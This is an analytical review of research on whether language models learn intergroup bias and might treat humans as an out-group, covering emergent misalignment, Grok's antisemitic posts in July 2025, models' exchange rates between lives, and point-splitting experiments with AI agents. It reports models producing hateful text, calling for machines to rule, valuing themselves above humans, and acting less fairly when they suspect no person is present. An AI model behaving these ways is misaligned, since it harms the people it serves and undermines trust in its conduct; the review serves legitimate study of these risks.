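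Even a strong result would not show that the hateful pages in a pretraining corpus have the same effect, because the proportions are so different. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in fine-tuning sets and found that misalignment appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5% bad examples, before any misaligned answers appeared. Hateful pages probably make up well under 1% of a corpus, mixed in with billions of others. But a model learns its characters in pretraining, so a small share of hateful pages might matter there in ways that a small share of bad examples in fine-tuning would not.

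### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, posted hateful messages though no one had fine-tuned it on bad code. According to Tikvah (2025), a Jewish ideas site, Musk decided in June 2025 that Grok was too politically correct and told his staff to change it. Three weeks later it was posting rants about Jews and calling itself MechaHitler, after a video game villain.

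xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model, not the model itself. For about 16 hours, the company said, outdated instructions had made Grok follow the posts it was replying to, even when they contained extremist views. The instructions had told it to match the tone of a post, to reply like a human and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact thought that both the instructions and the training material had probably played a part. One of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, said that Grok had learned partly from posts on X and that chatbots are extremely sensitive to changes in their instructions.

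The episode belongs in the groups-only case. Grok's reported targets were Jews, and it praised Hitler, whose movement exalted one people. A system that answers hateful posts in their own tone takes on the posters' loyalties as well as their hatreds, and those posters count themselves among the people worth defending. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok's replies are also poor evidence of its own disposition, because it was instructed to imitate the posts. The referee who wrote about misanthropy found the similarity to emergent misalignment striking and suggested that the effect may now have occurred outside the laboratory. That is possible, but only the antisemitism matches, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o also called for machines to rule over everyone.

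Other models also drift toward attacking Jews. KhudaBukhsh, a researcher quoted in The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism*, said that Jews were among the top three groups that language models attack, even unprovoked. When his team started with a very different group, a model would begin attacking Jews by the second or third step. In his description, the hostility moved from one minority to another that human bigots have singled out for centuries, rather than widening to people in general.

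### The price of a life

Preferences between lives offer a test with no villain and no hateful language. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models many choices between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another. They then fitted a scale of value to the choices. On this scale, the value of saving N people grows with the logarithm of N:

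value = a × ln(N) + b

The numbers a and b depend on who the people are. The exchange rate between two nationalities is the number of people of one that the model treats as worth one person of the other. If a is the same for both, the rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. This preference between groups is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply absorbed the hatreds of the web, since English-language bigots are more likely to despise Pakistanis than Americans. The order may owe more to text sympathetic to poorer countries, or to post-training against prejudice, but the exchange rates between lives aren't enough to show which.

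The sizes of the exchange rates should be treated with more caution than their order, because a small change in a model's choices can produce a much larger ratio. In a hypothetical case where b differs by 1 between two nationalities and a is 0.5 for both, the exchange rate is e², so one life of one nationality counts as much as about seven of the other. If a is 0.25 and the difference in b is the same, the rate is e⁴, or about 55.

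Critics have also attacked the question formats in such studies. A model that has to choose between two outcomes can't answer that they are equally good. Researchers who tested models' cultural preferences on rating scales got very different results depending on whether the scale had a neutral option. They warned that a tester could, even unintentionally, pick a format that makes a model seem to favour almost any culture, and that a model's answers in one narrow setting may not predict what it does in another. A preference for Pakistani lives in a forced choice might disappear if the model could decline to rank lives.

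Exchange rates between nationalities can't show how a model regards humanity as a whole. If a model came to care half as much about everybody, a and b would both halve and the rates would stay the same. The "Ascent of Man" scores have the same limitation. A low opinion of humans would show only in a comparison with something nonhuman.

Mazeika and colleagues also report cases in which a model valued itself above humans. This finding bears more directly on hostility to humanity than any ranking of nations does, because it compares humans as a whole with something else. But it doesn't establish hostility, since a model could value AI systems highly and still wish people well, just as a woman who would save her own dog before a stranger doesn't necessarily hate strangers.

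## Humanity as the out-group of an AI system

The fear that hateful text could make a machine hostile to everyone has a stronger form, in which it doesn't matter whom the text attacks. A model might learn from countless quarrels between human groups how people treat outsiders, and then follow their example with itself on the inside:

1. Language models learn from human text a general pattern of favouring "us" over "them", whoever the two groups are.
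2. An AI system can class itself as something other than human.
3. For such a system, humans are the most obvious "them".
4. So it could turn the hostility it has learned on humanity, even if its training text contained no misanthropy.

The argument relies on intergroup bias, which means favouring the in-group over the out-group because of the boundary between them. It doesn't require adding up the hatreds of different writers. A racist's affection for his own people isn't reassuring, because an AI system that took on his bias would favour its own kind over humans.

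### Groups that mean nothing

The standard evidence that people have this bias is the minimal-group experiment, which the social psychologist Henri Tajfel described in 1970. He divided schoolboys from a suburb of Bristol into two groups. In one version he told them he had sorted them by their guesses at the number of dots on a screen, but he had assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two others whom he knew only by a number and a group. He could give nothing to himself and had no quarrel with the other group. Most boys gave more to members of their own group, and they often gave their own group less than they could have if that put it further ahead of the other group. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, notes that researchers have since found the same favouritism across cultures and ages.

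If language models had learned this tendency to favor one's own group, the distinction between people and machines might trigger it as easily as a story that groups people by how they estimate dots. Hu and colleagues found a similar bias in how models complete "We are" and "They are", but a positive sentence about "us" doesn't deprive anyone else of anything.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models divide points. The agents in each simulated society, usually eight, were copies of one model and were split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as the own-group member's points minus the other member's, and the label effect as the increase in favouritism when the prompt showed the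 groups' names.

When agents had to give all ten points away, as in earlier studies of models, the label effect was 6.23 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 9.57 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When they could keep points for themselves, it fell to 1.84 and 2.25. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when they had to give everything away, and their median fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in the study, showed almost no label effect in either version. The effect may be larger when agents can't keep points partly because the label is then the only thing a model has to go on, so using it looks like the purpose of the exercise.

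Favouritism returned once agents had a history together. After ten rounds in which they could see who gave what to whom, it rose by another 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models and extended to strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real histories with invented ones. Agents that had seen everyone split the points evenly showed little or no favouritism. Agents that had seen their own group favour the other group did the same on all 15 models. GPT-6 Astra had split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play, but it gave its own side 5.6 points more after an invented history in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders but hardly copied its selfishness.

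Many models therefore favour "us" over "them", but less automatically than the argument assumes. They mostly treat outsiders the way they have seen their own group treat outsiders. If that holds outside the game, how AI systems treat people would depend on how they have seen other AI systems treat people. Training text may supply some of that history, for example through stories in which machines turn on their makers, but Chen tested only histories given in the prompt.

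Agents running on the 11 stronger OpenAI models also treated an outsider who had been generous to them better than a member of their own group who had been stingy. Agents on the four smallest models favored the group member. A person who had dealt fairly with one of the stronger agents might be safe with it whatever it thought of humans in general. Someone who had mistreated it might not be, because agents gave almost none of their ten points to a named member of their own group who had persecuted them.

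### Whether an AI system counts itself as human

People wrote nearly all the text used to pretrain a model, and when they write "we humans" or "our ancestors", they include themselves. A model that learns to predict such sentences learns a "we" that covers the whole species. It may therefore count itself as part of that "we", in which case the pattern of "us against them" would give it no reason to become hostile to humanity.

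But the same model can speak as an outsider when the context calls for it. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed the first three and a half days of Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. The 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Language about identity appeared in 68.1% of distinct messages, and the phrase "my human" in 9.4% of messages.

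Agents that talk this way put people in a separate category. The phrase also implies a tie to one person, much as it does when people post in the voice of their dogs. Holtz leaves open whether the agents were imitating human conversation or doing something of their own. About a third of the messages were exact copies of viral templates, so some of the language probably spread by copying.

An AI system can thus class itself as non-human with little encouragement, and this step of the argument goes no further. But someone can know they are different from a group without taking sides against it. An immigrant, for example, may know she was born elsewhere and still say "we" about the country she lives in.

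### When the other group is human

The most direct test of whether agents treat humans as "them" is *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Chongqing University in China. The study used 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table, and received nothing itself. Column 7 gave both recipients the same number of points. Lower-numbered columns gave more to the member of the agent's own group and less to the member of the other group.

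The researchers used three kinds of table, which differed in how many points the other side lost for each point the agent's side gained. In the double-penalty table, most steps toward column 1 gave the agent's side 2 more points and took 4 from the other side. In the equal-penalty table, each step moved one point from one side to the other. In the half-penalty table, most steps toward column 1 gave the agent's side 4 more points and took 2 from the other.

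In one setting, the researchers split the 64 agents at random into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. As a baseline, agents also chose between two members of the same group. These choices averaged between 6.47 and 7.05 in both settings, close to the even split.

| Table | Column 1 gives own group / other group | Column 7 gives each | Average choice, other group AI | Average choice, other group human |
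|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | +12 / −21 | 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | +18 / +6 | +12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | +19 / −14 | −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When all the participants were AI agents, the average choice was 2.1, 2.7 and 3.9 columns lower, respectively, than for two members of the agent's own group. In the equal-penalty table, a typical choice of column 4 gives the agent's own side 15 points and the other side 9, instead of 12 each. When the other group was human, no average differed from its baselines by more than 0.2 columns. The large bias had disappeared, although given the standard errors, a bias of about half a column could have gone unnoticed.

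Wang and colleagues think models absorb intergroup bias from human text but also learn a norm of consideration for humans, which restrains the bias only while the agent believes it is dealing with a person. Their evidence is that the bias returned when agents came to doubt this. However, no condition simply left agents unsure. The researchers planted the doubts by adding notes to the agents' memories, such as a remark that the trials looked more like a scripted study than a live interaction. With such notes, the average choices in the three tables were 6.34, 3.05 and 2.82. In the equal-penalty and half-penalty tables, agents showed at least as much favouritism as they had among themselves.

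That result is less alarming than it first looks, because agents that are fair when they believe they are dealing with people, and unfair when they suspect that nobody is there, are not hostile to humans. They could still hurt someone by wrongly suspecting that nobody is there, which is a risk wherever an agent can't check whether it is dealing with a person. The notes also suggested to the agents that the trials were staged, and a model that believes this has less reason to be careful with anybody.

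A more basic weakness of the experiment is that each agent's profile described it as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, an age and hobbies. One agent said it chose column 1 to support its own group and its "classmate". The agents on the "AI" side were therefore playing human children, and it is unclear whether any of them classed itself as a machine. The study shows that the word "human" made GPT-4o mini fairer, but not how a system that thought of itself as an AI would treat people.

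The set-up also copies Tajfel's closely, down to the number of participants in his first experiment, so the model may have been reproducing a result from psychology textbooks. Chen's invented histories are partial evidence against this, because a model repeating the textbook result would not have favoured the other group after seeing its own group do so.

Finally, the points have no value outside the experiment. A model loses nothing by being unfair to an imaginary stranger, so its choices may be a poor guide to what it would do with someone's wages or medicine. This doubt applies equally to the reassuring half of the result, because the model also lost nothing by being fair to humans. Chen's agents could at least keep points, but they had no use for them. Better evidence would come from agents that do ordinary work, such as ranking job applications, and can't easily tell a test from the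 real thing.

### Whether models prefer machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested more practical choices. They had five models choose between two offers of the same item, one described by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 products from an online marketplace, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. As a check on quality, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

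| Offer | Chose GPT-4's description: models | Chose GPT-4's description: people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gaps were smaller, and there was none for films. Laurito and colleagues call the preference an implicit "antihuman" bias. They modelled their design on studies in which employers receive identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic origins. Employers can infer something about an applicant from a name, but the models received no information about authorship, so they may have preferred the prose regardless of who wrote it.

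Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing. The same five models had written the descriptions and chosen between them, so he could compare how often a model chose its own text with the rate expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general leaning toward machine prose. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.14), and the analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of five points. The models seem to share a taste for machine prose. Żatuchin also cites research in which models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever had written it. Models probably find one another's prose predictable, which would explain much of their preference for it.

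This rules out much loyalty to one's own model, but loyalty to AI systems in general could also explain a preference shared by all the models. To separate loyalty from taste, researchers have to change the author's name while keeping the text the same. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes such a test with literary passages, some of which carried false labels. The labels shifted the choices of 13 models toward text marked as human by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for people. The bias also appeared when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

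So models prefer machine prose when they aren't told who wrote it, but once they are told, they prefer text they believe a human wrote. They may have learned this second preference from people who look down on machine writing, or from post-training. Either way, it is the opposite of what we would expect if they regarded humans as the out-group.

The preference for machine prose could still harm people. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the price of the AI writing help that people would need to compete for the attention of AI buyers. They also suggest that some of the apparent bias against humans may be ordinary prejudice against particular groups of humans, since human prose contains signs of a writer's class, race or nationality and model prose mostly doesn't.

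An AI system's out-group may also consist of other machines. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies mixed populations of agents grouped by model family, and reports that prompting agents with an identity makes them cooperate less. When an agent bargains for a customer against a rival company's agent, its opponent is the other agent and the customer is on its side. Some evidence points the other way, since some models valued themselves above people in forced choices. But none of these studies found that a system that knew it was an AI and was dealing with humans treated them as the enemy.

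### Favouring one's own without hating others

The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that favouring one's own group does not require hostility to other groups. In her view, much discrimination consists of reserving trust, help and sympathy for insiders. If models have learned this kind of bias, a system that sees people as outsiders would not necessarily be hostile to humanity.

The tables that Wang and colleagues used can't settle which kind it was, because an agent could not help its own side without costing the other side something. The pattern of choices gives a hint, though. Suppose an agent gives each point that the other side receives a weight of *v*, compared with 1 for its own side's points. A typical step toward column 1 is then worth

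double-penalty table: 2 − 4*v*
equal-penalty table: 1 − *v*
half-penalty table: 4 − 2*v*

An agent that wanted the other side to suffer would have a negative *v*, so every step towards column 1 would be worth taking and it would choose that column in all three tables. On average, the agents went 36% of the way from their even-handed baseline to column 1 in the double-penalty table, 46% in the equal-penalty table and 68% in the half-penalty table. They held back more when favouritism did more damage, which suggests that many of them gave the other side's losses some weight, though a few could have gone all the way to column 1 without the averages showing it.

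Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a better design for human players in 2008. Their players could pay to help their own group, or pay the same amount to help it and also harm the other group. Nearly all contributions went to the option that didn't harm the other group.

Lee came closer to this design with AI agents, because his agents could choose friendly and hostile actions separately. Each simulation had 20 agents, half given the meaningless label Kappa and half Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent could compliment another agent chosen at random, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, do nothing in particular, criticise it or gossip about a third agent. Every agent kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, which rose after friendly actions and fell after hostile ones. Lee ran the simulation with six small open models, 20 times for each condition.

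Agents trusted both groups equally when the labels were hidden, but all six models favoured their own group when the labels were visible. The gap in trust ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model. The agents mostly gave their friendly actions to their own group and stayed neutral toward the other. For Qwen3, the share of neutral actions was 30 percentage points higher toward outsiders than toward insiders. In simulations with Falcon, trust within groups ended at 0.67, almost the same as with hidden labels, while trust between groups fell to 0.62. Limiting the number of cooperative actions did not significantly increase the bias in any model, although Lee had expected that it might sharpen the rivalry.

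This looks like Brewer's kind of favouritism. Some results point the other way. In *I Am Not Them*, for example, models with a cultural identity rejected the other culture's values more than they embraced their own. But that study measured agreement with statements, whereas Lee's agents had a chance to be nasty to outsiders and did not take it more often.

If AI systems controlled most of the food, medicine and protection that people need, neutral treatment, with favours withheld, would put humans in serious trouble even if no system wished them harm. A system that cared only about its own kind would lack even the tiny preference for human survival on which Christiano rested his hope. Brewer's point thus removes hostility from the argument's conclusion but leaves indifference, which Greenblatt considered the likelier cause of mass death.

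Such a bias would also be hard to spot. Counting the compliments and criticisms in Lee's simulations would have revealed little, because the bias showed only in who received them. The gap in trust was still growing after 500 turns. Its growth rate depended on Lee's rules, under which each friendly act raised trust and each agent saw its trust scores before acting, so the figures can't be applied to real systems. The models were also small, and Chen found almost no response to bare labels in several much more capable models.

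### A larger group that includes both

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed reducing intergroup bias through a common in-group identity. When members of two groups start to see themselves as one larger group, such as a single team or nation, they show the former outsiders some of the favour they once kept for insiders. Developers could try the same with AI systems by training them to think of themselves and their users as colleagues or as members of one civilisation. Human text would help, because writers sometimes use "we" to mean everyone.

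Models seem to change allegiance easily. Chen moved agents to a different group and then had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old group's label and one with the new. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger with the new label. Agents might therefore quickly adopt a shared label for people and machines, but someone else could then replace it. An agent that a company has taught to say "we" with its users might stop siding with them as soon as a different prompt told it that it belonged with the machines.

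A common identity can also work against the weaker party, as when in-group projection leads Germans to see Poles as inferior Europeans. If AI systems and people were all "intelligent beings", a system could easily treat speed, memory and consistency as what makes a good member. By that standard, people would be inferior members of the group that was supposed to protect them.

A protection that depends less on group membership may be safer. Questionnaire studies of identification with all humanity found that people's sense of responsibility for others is partly separate from their feeling of belonging to the same group. Doctors, for example, owe care to patients of any nationality. The GPT-4o mini agents that were fair to humans may have followed a similar rule, since the researchers had told them the humans were in the other group.
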